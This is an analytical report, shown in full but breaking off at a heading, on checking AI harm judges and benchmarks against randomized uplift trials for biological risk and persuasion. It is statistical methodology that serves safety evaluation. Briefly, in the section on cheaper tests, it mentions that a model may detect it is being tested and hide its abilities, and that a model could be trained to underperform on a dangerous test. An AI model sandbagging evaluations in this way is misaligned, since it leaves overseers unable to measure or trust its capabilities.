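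Their table also suggests how much results can vary. It lists a ratio of 2.1 from Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a task about planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic's next report gave the same model a ratio of 1.5 on the same kind of task, which was not significant. The table gives no sample size for either result, so readers can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

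*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts more weight on avoiding false alarms. It recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, with some room for less strict levels in repeat studies and very large ones. It does so because early studies can set precedents for a young field, and because researchers can choose among many analyses, some of which will produce an impressive result by luck. It also cites evidence that effects in repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences are typically less than half as large as in the originals.

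At this significance level, a trial with 80% power would need about 539 people per arm to detect a doubling from 6.6%, instead of 318. A trial with 77 per arm would have only about an 8% chance of detecting it. Testing whether a model helps one group more than another, such as novices more than experts, takes roughly four times as many people as measuring the overall effect. According to the guidelines, some research teams may find the requirements hard to meet, and nobody has yet tested whether following them makes studies better.

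If a trial used to check harm judgments misses real uplift, the developer may loosen a judge that was correctly strict. If it finds uplift where there is none, the developer may keep blocking harmless questions from scientists. With a fixed number of participants, a stricter significance level reduces false alarms but increases misses. Reducing both requires more or better data. For this purpose, reporting the estimated ratio and its margin of error is more useful than arguing over whether the result is statistically significant.

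Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos reject the aim of statistical power. They argue that a formal test doesn't make sense because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would rather record in detail what participants do at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes. They also say that nobody currently uses these studies to make a yes-or-no decision.

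Detailed observation helps show why a judge is wrong. At Los Alamos, participants complained that ChatGPT o1's answers were often so detailed that reading them slowed the work down. A judge that rewards detail would give those answers high scores for harm. But observing ten people can't show how often this happens or whether the model helped overall. Developers need some estimate of the size of the effect to make yes-or-no decisions about releases and safeguards.

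Romero-Severson and colleagues do offer a rule of thumb for sample size. They suggest dividing one by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, this means at least 100 people with the model, which they say would allow researchers to detect a success that occurs about 1% of the time. But with 100 people and a 1% success rate, the chance of seeing even one success is

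$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would require 299 people. It is also unclear why an attacker's persistence should determine how rare the successes are that the trial has to detect. A single success with the model also wouldn't show that the model had caused it.

### Cheaper tests that rule a risk out

Developers can't pay for a large trial every time they release a model, so they need to know when a cheaper test is enough. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that benchmarks and similar tests can show that a model is not dangerous in a particular way. If a model still lacks the knowledge a task requires after testers have made a serious effort to get the best out of it, it probably can't help a novice much with that task. SecureBio says such a test costs tens to hundreds of thousands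 of dollars to develop, while a trial with enough statistical power costs millions. METR's account puts the cost of LAB-Bench at $2.9 million, well above SecureBio's range for tests, so developing a new benchmark may not save money.

SecureBio acknowledges that a benchmark can wrongly clear a model. Testers may fail to draw out the model's knowledge, or the model may detect that it is being tested and hide its abilities. A company could also train a model to do badly on one dangerous test while its underlying abilities keep growing. Wrongly clearing a model could be catastrophic, and SecureBio considers it much worse than wrongly flagging a safe one.

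Trials can also make a dangerous model look safe. SecureBio warns that people may read a trial as showing "no risk" when they should conclude that "this design can't see the risk". It says very small laboratory studies are little better than anecdotes and considers only the Active Site trial large enough so far. Even that trial was too small to detect a doubling reliably.

Using benchmarks to rule out risks works best for weak models. According to METR's account, AI models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so a developer can seldom clear a leading model with a low score. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, since novices in the Active Site trial gained much less than many experts had expected from the models' scores. A developer could still use benchmarks to clear small or specialised models and save its money for trials of those that score well.

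SecureBio also proposes using trials to improve the cheap tests. Researchers would read participants' conversations to find the points where a model helped or misled them, then find or write a benchmark that tests the same ability. If a later model does better on that benchmark, it may also get novices past the point where they failed before. SecureBio calls such measures "correlates of uplift", by analogy with the blood measurements used to predict whether a vaccine will protect people. A good one would cost about a tenth as much as a trial, and developers could use it before releasing a model. But researchers would first have to check it against trials large enough to show real differences between models.

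## How cheaper judgments have compared with trial results

Researchers have rarely compared cheaper judgments with trial results. In laboratory biology, the judgments that can be compared are forecasts, participants' opinions and scores on written tasks, none of which are ratings of a model's individual answers. The evidence is better for persuasion, because an online experiment can measure in one sitting whether a chatbot has changed someone's mind. Researchers there have compared a judge's scores for a model's replies with what people did afterwards.

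### Forecasts of the Active Site result

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a survey that Parry, Williams and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute before the Active Site trial had a result. The 77 respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. They predicted what share of participants in each arm would complete all three core tasks.

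| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. For people with models, the overall median forecast was about five times the actual rate. The superforecasters' median was about three times the actual rate, and the virologists' was nearly eight times.

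The actual rates are uncertain too, since there were only nine successes. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 3% to 14% for the internet group and about 2% to 13% for the group with models. The median forecast of 12% for the internet group is within its interval, but even the superforecasters' 16% for the group with models looks too high.

It is less clear which forecasters were best. Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasts, and in more than 75% of the samples the superforecasters gave the lowest medians and the virologists the highest. They call this order robust, but with 17 virologists it could be partly due to chance, and none of their tests comparing one group with the others was statistically significant. They also warn against drawing firm conclusions about expertise from a single noisy trial.

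A forecast of two success rates contains a judgment about how hard the task is and another about how much the model helps. The virologists were furthest off mainly because they thought beginners would find the work much easier than it was. Their medians imply a risk ratio of 40/30, or about 1.3, compared with 2 for the superforecasters and 2.25 for the whole sample. The trial's raw ratio was 0.79, and the statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted afterwards gave 1.32 for the same three tasks. On uplift, then, the virologists may have come closest. (This is a rough comparison, because a ratio of two medians need not match the ratio that any one forecaster had in mind.)

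The researchers who planned the trial also expected a larger effect than it found. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate effects in social science experiments. A model judge that forecasts success rates might have the same bias. A developer could correct for the bias if it were consistent, but one trial can't show whether it is.

### From a trial result to the risk of an outbreak

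The survey also asked how much a trial result should change estimates of real harm. Forecasters gave the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the range of estimates narrowed. Parry and colleagues describe the narrowing as growing consensus, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so some may simply have moved towards the group.

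Respondents then imagined a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. If only 5% of people with models succeeded, the median risk of an outbreak was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if 25% succeeded and to 1.3% if 50% did. These three points lie close to a straight line:

$$\text{outbreak risk (\%)} \approx 0.2 + 0.02 \times \text{success rate with models (\%)}.$$

A fivefold rise in laboratory success therefore roughly doubled the estimated risk. The risk may have risen less than fivefold partly because the question also covered accidental releases, such as leaks from professional laboratories, which have little to do with whether a novice can use a chatbot.

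The line shows how a trial result could feed into an estimate of harm, but each point on it is an opinion, and most of the people who gave those opinions had just overestimated the trial's result. The outcome in 2028 will barely test their opinions, because a year without an outbreak is likely at either 0.3% or 1.3%. The 15 respondents who forecast the trial most accurately gave a somewhat lower median, 0.18% before the result and 0.10% after it. Parry and colleagues say the choice of 15 was arbitrary, and people who accurately forecast how novices perform in a laboratory won't necessarily be accurate about epidemics.

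Most respondents expected models to become more helpful, but only slowly. Their median forecast for people with models was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that models' benchmark scores have been rising faster than most forecasters expected, so these forecasts may be too low.

### What participants thought of the models

Asking participants whether a model helped them takes little effort. In the Active Site trial, participants with models found them less helpful in week 8 than in week 2, while those in the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the users' disappointment to the models rather than to the difficulty of the work. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

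On the main outcome, the users' opinion moved towards the trial's result and the non-users' moved away from it. But the users could not know how they would have done without a model. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, and a participant who benefited would have remembered only several weeks of failed attempts. A poor opinion of a model is therefore weak evidence that it gave no uplift.

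Participants' sense that a model helped them is also unreliable. In the cloning task, participants with models submitted their first materials request sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right materials at about the same rate. A participant could easily have mistaken the early start for progress.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Scale AI and SecureBio, provides similar evidence from tasks done at a computer. When participants said they were 100% confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both groups, though having a model made it somewhat better.

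The same participants may also have misjudged what kind of help mattered. When asked what was most useful, 35% chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. But access to models raised the share of responses that corrected a major error by about 37 percentage points (95% interval about 6 to 67), with no significant change in how often people explained things in their own words. This is weak evidence, because the interval is wide and language models counted the corrections and explanations. If the finding is right, judging harm mainly by how clearly an output explains things could miss much of the help.

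### Written tasks against laboratory tasks

The Scale AI and SecureBio study found much more uplift than the Active Site trial. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people with some scientific training and programming experience did longer coding tasks, and most did only one. Models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

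The study describes this as being 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares successes divided by failures in each group. With the rounded rates, the two ratios are

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{0.17/0.83}{0.05/0.95} \approx 3.9, \qquad \text{risk ratio} = \frac{0.17}{0.05} = 3.4.$$

Active Site's 1.42 for a typical laboratory task should therefore be compared with about 3.4. The gap is still large, and 3.4 is above the laboratory trial's 95% interval, which ended at 2.62. Newer models can't explain the gap, since both studies used models from mid-2025. The difference in participants might explain some of it, because most of the written questions went to ten people.

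The most likely reason is that a written question is finished once someone has the right answer, while most of the laboratory work still remains at that point. One exception in the written study fits this explanation. Models gave no measurable benefit on a long virology task for which every participant received the scientific paper describing the method. People with models scored 0.534 out of 1, and people without them scored 0.582. This evidence is imperfect because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and the models refused some requests.

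Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a set of molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 0.492 and novices with models scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, another biology test, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where the best model alone scored 0.211 and novices with models scored 0.278. But some participants had found full questions from that exam online, so this result doesn't show much about working with a model.

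The scores suggest that novices don't get all the help a model could give them, and that they may still fail in the laboratory even with a correct answer. A judge that reads only the model's text doesn't account for either problem, so its scores will tend to overstate how much the model helps novices.

Tests of a model's knowledge have the same problem. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, give the example of a test in which models look for errors planted in published laboratory protocols. An attacker could look up the correct protocol, so it is unclear whether the test measures any skill an attacker would need.

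### Ratings of persuasiveness

Persuasion is a useful field for checking judgments because trials are short and need no laboratory. Researchers can ask people to rate how persuasive a message is and measure people's views before and after they read it. The rating serves as the harm judgment and the change in views as the trial outcome.

Judgments and trial results often disagree. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of work on persuasion and deception by language models, reports that earlier research found only a weak relationship between how effective an argument seems and how effective it is. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the evidence, notes that a reader can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own view. For example, someone who already supports a policy may give a well-written argument for it the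 highest rating.

Many researchers still use ratings. According to *I understand your perspective* (2026), much of the work on persuasion by language models concerns how persuasive people think the models are. A developer who asks raters how much an answer "would help" an attacker relies on similar perceptions, and the raters usually know less about making weapons than readers know about their own opinions.

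*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) measured whether people went along with what a model told them, and compared the models with humans who had a financial incentive to persuade. The models' messages were longer and more complex than the humans'. Their emotional content had no significant effect on persuasion, so emotional language would have been a poor guide for a grader judging how persuasive the messages were.

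Models arguing for false answers also became less persuasive as the experiment went on, while people kept following truthful models at a steady rate. A grader who scored each message separately would have missed this, because the change was in the readers. The same could happen in a laboratory, where a novice may stop trusting a chatbot that has misled them twice, even when it is right.

### Scores for a model's replies and what people did next

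*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the closest public test of scores for individual answers against a trial's outcome. It covers nine experiments on public policy, investment and health supplements, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In each experiment, about a third of participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them towards one side.

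In one version of these instructions, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, they gave it the same goal without mentioning tactics and told it not to deceive anyone. They then recorded whether participants had changed their views and whether they would act on them. In the policy experiments, for instance, participants could sign a petition or give up part of their bonus to support a campaign group. They learned only at the end that the group was fictitious.

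A model judge then checked every reply from the policy experiments for eight manipulative tactics. The researchers had tested the judge on 499 replies, using annotations from crowd workers, experts and their own team. The judge found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other version.

The first version was more than three times as manipulative by the judge's measure, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often people changed their views or acted on them. Both versions did better than the cards on three of the four outcomes. A developer who used the judge's scores to predict which version would influence more people would have expected a large difference that the experiments didn't find.

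This is strong evidence because the researchers assigned people to the two versions at random. But they could have missed a small difference, and a model that can't use manipulation may compensate with better arguments. In the investment experiments, the version instructed to manipulate did strengthen people's existing views more often, and in the health experiments it changed more people's minds. The researchers had validated the judge only on policy conversations and used it only there, so nobody can tell whether its scores would have predicted the investment and health results.

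Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual conversations. People were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. A harm score that counts fear and guilt in the same way as the other tactics will therefore predict influence poorly. But the researchers tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for how many they tested, so some of these links may be due to chance.

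The comparison between conversations has another weakness, which would also affect a similar study in biology. A model may appeal to fear more often when somebody is resisting. Suppose that these appeals have no effect, and that 60% of open-minded people and 20% of stubborn people change their minds with or without them. There are 100 people in each group, and the model appeals to fear with 20 of the open-minded people and 80 of the stubborn ones. Of the 100 people who hear such an appeal, 28 change their minds (12 open-minded and 16 stubborn). Of the 100 who don't, 52 change their minds (48 open-minded and 4 stubborn). Appeals to fear would wrongly seem to make people less likely to change their minds.

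In a laboratory trial, struggling novices will probably ask more questions and receive more detailed answers. High harm scores could then correlate with failure even if the answers helped. To avoid this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to versions of a model whose answers get different scores, as the Google DeepMind team did.

The judge was arguably never meant to predict influence. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself, whether or not it works, because it bypasses people's reasoning. The judge may measure manipulation in this sense well. In that case its scores aren't wrong, but it would be a mistake to use them to estimate how many people a model will sway.

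No public study of dangerous biology appears to have compared the harm scores of individual answers with how well the people who received them did. Neither Hong and colleagues nor the Scale AI and SecureBio study reports such a comparison. Active Site kept records of participants' conversations, so it could use a judge to score the answers and check whether people who received higher-scoring answers got further. This would cost much less than a new trial, but the result would have the weakness described above.

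### Simulated users

Another way to avoid the cost of a trial is to have a language model play the user. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Simulation*, using retail tasks in which an AI agent deals with a customer. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones.

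*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start than people did, objected less when things went wrong, and tended to rate the agent more favourably. A simulated novice in a biology trial would probably differ from real novices in the same ways. It might describe dying cells precisely in its first message, while a real beginner might not notice for days that the cells were dying.

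Making the simulation sound more human doesn't necessarily solve this. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) simulated people discussing the board game Othello with an AI assistant. Adding 14 examples of real messages to the prompt raised the similarity in style between simulated and real messages from 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 is identical. But the simulated players still gave exact board positions more often than people did, and thinking aloud drew different responses from the assistant. The researchers therefore replayed real people's messages to test cause and effect.

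*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more favourable result, based on 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. When simulated users were given a detailed profile of a real person's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings, which is good enough for a rough ranking. But the simulation predicted how people would rate a tutor, and the comparison did not check whether the students had learned any mathematics. It would be risky to assume that the same method could predict whether novices can grow cells.

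### Finding out why a judgment and a trial disagree

If a judge gives a model's answers high harm scores but a trial finds little uplift, the developer should first check whether the two really disagree, since a trial as small as Active Site's can't rule out a doubling.

If the disagreement is real, the judge could be wrong, but there are other explanations. Leaving aside people who would have succeeded anyway, the share of participants whom a model helps to complete a step is roughly

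$$\text{helped} = \text{asked} \times \text{correct} \times \text{carried out}.$$

Here "asked" is the share of participants who put a useful question to the model, "correct" is the share of those who got a correct answer, and "carried out" is the share of those with a correct answer who then did the work successfully. If the three are 60%, 90% and 50%, the model helps 27% of participants. Halving any one of them reduces this to 13.5%, so the trial's result alone can't show which one fell. The judge reads only the answers, so it can at best estimate "correct".

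The developer can look for the cause with some extra tests:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment is wrong | Specialists check the answers that participants received | High-scoring answers contain errors that would stop the work |
| Users got too little from the model | A skilled user takes the same problems to the same model | The skilled user gets correct answers that participants didn't get |
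| The outcome is too hard for anyone like the participants | Some novices work from instructions that specialists have tested | They fail almost as often as everyone else |
| The model is out of date | The current model answers participants' original questions | It gives correct answers where the older model made mistakes |

Only the third test needs new participants, so it makes sense to do the others first. Replaying the original questions is cheap and keeps the users' bad wording, which a simulated user might tidy up. But it works best for the opening question of a conversation, because a real user's later questions would have depended on the answers they got.

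The cloning task at Active Site shows that judgments and trial results can differ for several reasons at once. Some participants followed a model's wrong advice about which DNA to use, and a judge that rated this advice as highly harmful would have been wrong. Others failed despite a workable approach, which suggests that the laboratory work itself was hard. A developer who compared current models' answers with the 2025 result would also be comparing different models from those used in the trial.

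The written study is an easier case. The models alone often beat the novices who used them, so a high score for the models' knowledge would have been correct.

Sometimes the problem is how the developer scores the outcome. Ho and Berg looked at the threshold that Anthropic set for its trial of Claude Opus 4, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. The threshold for significant extra risk seemed to be five times the internet group's score of 25%, which would put it at 125%. If 100% was the highest possible score, no model could have reached the threshold, and the trial's result would have contradicted any judgment that the model was dangerous.

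A developer who loosens the judge whenever a trial finds less uplift than expected will often make the judge worse, because the right response depends on the cause. If the answers were wrong, the developer should correct the judge. If the users were unskilled, lowering the harm scores would be dangerous, because attackers can practise and future users may know more about getting help from a model. If hardly anyone could do the task, an earlier step would make a better comparison. If the model was out of date, the trial is no reason to change the current model's scores.

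A trial can also find uplift where a judge saw little harm. Many judges would probably give advice on keeping cells alive a low harm score because it reads like ordinary teaching, yet cell culture was the task where models seemed to help most in the Active Site trial. The judges could be right that the advice does no harm by itself. Before raising the score and refusing such questions, a developer would need evidence that the extra people who succeed at cell culture also go on to succeed at the rarer steps. The Active Site trial gave no clear evidence of this.

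## Fitting a calibration and keeping it current

Even if a developer has found that a model judge gives higher harm scores to models that help novices more, the developer still needs a rule that turns a score into a predicted effect. The data to fit this rule could come from trials of several models, from the conversations within one trial, or from an extra trial arm whose participants don't get the answers that the judge flags. Nobody appears to have published such a fitted rule for dangerous biology.

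### Comparing several models

Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT propose a regression in which each model with a completed trial supplies one data point:

$$U = \beta_1 BM_1 + \beta_2 BM_2 + \dots + \beta_n BM_n.$$

Here $U$ is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, each $BM$ is the model's score on a benchmark, and each $\beta$ is a fitted weight. To calibrate a harm judgment instead, the developer would put the same questions to every model, average the judge's scores for the answers, and fit

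$$\ln(\text{risk ratio}_m) = a + b\,s_m + e_m,$$

where $s_m$ is the average harm score of model $m$ and $e_m$ is whatever the score doesn't explain. The logarithm makes a doubling and a halving count as equally large effects. If $a$ is −0.1 and $b$ is 0.08, a model with a score of 7 has a predicted log ratio of 0.46, which is a risk ratio of about 1.6.

Noise in the trials limits how well any such rule can fit. For a typical laboratory task, the statistical model that Hong and colleagues fitted to the Active Site results gave a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 for the risk ratio. A 95% interval spans about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error of the log ratio is

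$$\frac{\ln 2.62 - \ln 0.74}{3.92} \approx 0.32.$$

Now assume that true log uplift varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 0.4. Nobody has measured this figure, but it would put about two thirds of models within a factor of 1.5 of the typical one. The variance of the trial results is then the variance of true uplift plus the variance of the error, the same model that *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) uses for choosing stand-ins for an experiment's main outcome. Even a perfect judge, whose scores followed true uplift exactly, would correlate with the trial results at only

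$$r = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.32^2}} \approx 0.78.$$

With six trials, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.78 runs from about −0.09 to 0.97, which is too wide to reliably tell a perfect judge from a mediocre or useless one. Raising the lower end above 0.5 would take about 19 trials, or some $36 million at Active Site's price. The trial's main outcome is noisier still. Its interval of 0.24 to 2.62 implies a standard error of 0.61, so even a perfect judge would correlate with the results at about 0.55.

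Testing several models against one control group would reduce the error in $b$ as well as the cost. If the control group does badly by chance, every model's ratio goes up by the same factor, which changes $a$ but not $b$. If the control group accounts for half of the error variance, removing its share raises the perfect judge's correlation to about 0.87.

The harm scores should come from outside the trial. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, 2024) shows that when effects are weak, the estimated relationship between two measures can be badly biased even with many experiments. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) adds that a simple analysis may lead researchers to choose a stand-in measure whose correlation with the main outcome comes mostly from noise. This can happen when both measures come from the same people. If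 one model's group happened to contain unusually able participants, they would draw better answers from the model and also complete more tasks, so scores taken from their conversations would seem to predict uplift. Scoring each model's answers to a fixed set of questions, asked separately from the trial, avoids this problem.

Adding more benchmarks to the equation won't make up for a lack of trials. With six trials, an equation with five predictors and a constant can fit the results exactly, even if they are random. Many benchmarks also measure much the same thing. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that five scores were enough to predict a newly released model's other scores with a median error of 4.83 points. Ridge regression partly helps by keeping the weights small, which limits how much any one predictor can dominate by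 chance. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) used it on a harmless problem, predicting how satisfied people would be with a model from its scores on individual test items.

The public data are far from sufficient. Vaccaro and colleagues list ratios for three Anthropic models on a written task about reconstructing a virus: 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. These are ratios of graders' scores, and they rise with each release, so anything else that does the same, including the release date, would appear to predict uplift. A developer would need to include some models that break this pattern, such as a small recent model that knows less biology than a large older one. The Active Site trial and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* don't provide usable data points either, because participants in both could use several models as they liked.

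If the judge were perfect and the relationship were a straight line, a calibration fitted to six trials could predict a new model's risk ratio to within a factor of about 1.5 either way, provided the model's score was within one standard deviation of the average. A trial of the new model alone would estimate it only to within a factor of about 1.9, because it would draw on one trial instead of six.

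### Ratios and differences when hardly anyone succeeds

The equation above predicts a ratio, which is a bad choice when the success rate without the model is close to zero. Suppose nobody out of 77 succeeds with the internet alone and three out of 77 succeed with the model. The ratio is infinite, so it can't go into a regression. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to each group, which gives a ratio of 7. But adding a tenth of each instead gives 31, so the size of the effect depends mostly on an arbitrary choice.

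Vaccaro and colleagues propose a warning flag for a control group with no successes. This is a sensible reason to look closer, but the group may have been too small to include anyone who could do the task. If 1% of people can do a task unaided, a group of 76 has about a 47% chance of including none of them.

The difference between the two rates is always defined. In the example it is 3.9 percentage points. METR's account of the Active Site trial uses a difference in its hypothetical example of a future trial, where the uplift is 15 percentage points. That uplift would mean a ratio of about 3.3 for the core sequence, where 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, and about 1.3 for cell culture, where 55% succeeded. These would be the same effect under a rule fitted to differences but very different effects under one fitted to ratios.

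The difference matters more for estimating harm, but the ratio may carry over better to attackers who also have to obtain their own materials. A developer can avoid choosing too early by fitting the success rates themselves:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{task}} + A\,(c + b\,s_m).$$

Here $p$ is a participant's chance of success, $a_{\text{task}}$ reflects how hard the task is, and $A$ is 1 for people with the model and 0 for people without it, so the score $s_m$ affects predictions only for people with the model. The equation can't predict a success rate above 100%, and it can be fitted even when nobody in a group succeeded if the fit shares information between tasks, as Hong and colleagues' did. The developer can use the fitted equation to work out both the ratio and the difference for any starting rate.

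### When a score can stand in for an outcome

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to have strokes takes years, so researchers may measure blood pressure instead. Blood pressure is then a surrogate endpoint, which Weir and Taylor (2022) define in *Informed decision‐making* as a measure intended to substitute for the outcome that matters to patients. A harm score would be a surrogate for what people manage to do with an AI's output.

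The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the classic test in 1989. A surrogate should let researchers conclude that a treatment affects the real outcome whenever it affects the surrogate, and not otherwise. The central condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells researchers nothing more about the outcome. In simplified form,

$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S),$$

where $T$ is the real outcome, $S$ is the surrogate and $Z$ is the treatment. The surrogate must also predict the outcome. If a drug lowers blood pressure but damages the heart in some other way, patients with the same blood pressure will have different risks depending on whether they took the drug, and the condition fails.

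An ordinary uplift trial can't test this condition for a harm judgment, because the control group gets no model answers and so has no score. The developer would have to compare two models. Among participants whose answers had an average score of 6, suppose 30% succeed with model A and 45% with model B. Model B must help in some way the score doesn't measure. Its answers may contain fewer errors, or it may give more answers.

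Even in medicine, the condition has proved hard to use. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* explains that a single trial usually has too little statistical power to check them. Researchers therefore began to combine many trials and to ask separately whether patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes and whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate have larger effects on the outcome. Weir and Taylor quote British guidance warning that an association among patients isn't sufficient by itself. A developer's judge could likewise identify which participants will succeed but fail to identify which model helps people more.

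Weir and Taylor also describe the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would justify predicting an effect on the real outcome. A developer would want the reverse, the highest harm score at which it can still rule out too much uplift. Suppose it can accept any risk ratio below 2, and the predicted log ratio has a standard error of 0.2. It could clear a model only if the predicted ratio was below

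$$2 \times e^{-1.96 \times 0.2} \approx 1.35,$$

because at any higher prediction the interval would extend past 2. Fewer or noisier trials would make this limit lower, so a developer with poor data would have to be more cautious.

Companies that run online experiments use a related method, the surrogate index. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) defines it as a prediction of the long-run outcome from short-term measures and people's characteristics. In symbols, it is

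$$\mu(S, X) = E[Y \mid S, X],$$

the average long-run outcome $Y$ among people with short-term measures $S$ and characteristics $X$. Researchers learn this relationship from old data and apply it to the short-term results of a new experiment. The method can work well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue once the first month had passed.

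*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions that the index relies on. First, no hidden factor may affect both who gets the treatment and their outcomes, which random assignment ensures. Second, the surrogate and the known characteristics must together capture the treatment's entire effect on the outcome. A harm score is unlikely to meet this condition because it covers only the text. Third, the relationship between surrogate and outcome must be the same in the old data as in the new experiment. This assumption, called comparability, is doubtful for AI models because they keep changing.

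In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) applied the index to model judges. They collected answers from five versions of an AI system to 4,961 prompts and used a small share of trusted labels to calibrate a cheap judge. With trusted labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked pairs of versions correctly 99% of the time at about a fourteenth of the cost. Without calibration, none of the judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 50 repetitions. The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the study shows that a cheap judge can be calibrated to approximate an expensive one, but it doesn't test whether either judge can predict what people do with an answer.

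### Scoring the conversations within one trial

A developer that can't afford six trials could score the conversations from a single one and relate the scores to each participant's progress:

$$\text{progress}_i = a + b\,s_i + c\,\text{ability}_i + e_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the average score of the answers that participant $i$ received. A trial with 77 people in the AI group would supply 77 points instead of one. Matching scores to steps would sharpen the comparison, for example by setting answers about choosing DNA against whether the participant chose the right pieces.

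The difficulty is that able people ask better questions and so draw better answers. Suppose that 60% of able participants and 20% of the others succeed, whatever answers they receive. Three quarters of the people with high-scoring answers are able, compared with one quarter of the people with low-scoring answers. If the analysis leaves out ability, the apparent effect of a high score is

$$\text{true effect} + (0.60 - 0.20) \times (0.75 - 0.25) = 0 + 0.20.$$

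High scores would seem to raise success by 20 percentage points even though the answers made no difference.

In Active Site's trial, participants in the internet group who scored higher on a nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.44). Nobody in that group had a study chatbot, so better answers from a model can't explain the link. Adjusting for the test score would remove some of the bias, but a reasoning test doesn't measure patience or skill at asking questions. Struggling participants may also ask for more help, which would bias the result in the opposite direction, so the developer couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

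*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the same problem in business experiments. If a hidden factor affects both the short-term measure and the long-term outcome, predictions that ignore it overstate the effect. In the worst case, called the surrogate paradox, a change improves the short-term measure but makes the long-term outcome worse. A developer could cause this by training a model to write longer answers if the judge scores long answers higher but novices find them slow to use.

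Randomly giving some participants model A and others model B would remove the bias from ability. The developer could then estimate

$$\text{effect per score point} = \frac{p_A - p_B}{s_A - s_B}.$$

If 36% of participants succeed with model A and 30% with model B, and the models' answers average 7 and 5 on the judge's scale, each point corresponds to three percentage points of success. This calculation assumes that A and B differ only in ways that the score captures, so the score must be a good surrogate for success even when participants are randomised. The slope also compares users of one model with users of another, so it doesn't measure how either group would have done with the internet alone.

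### Withholding the answers that a judgment flags

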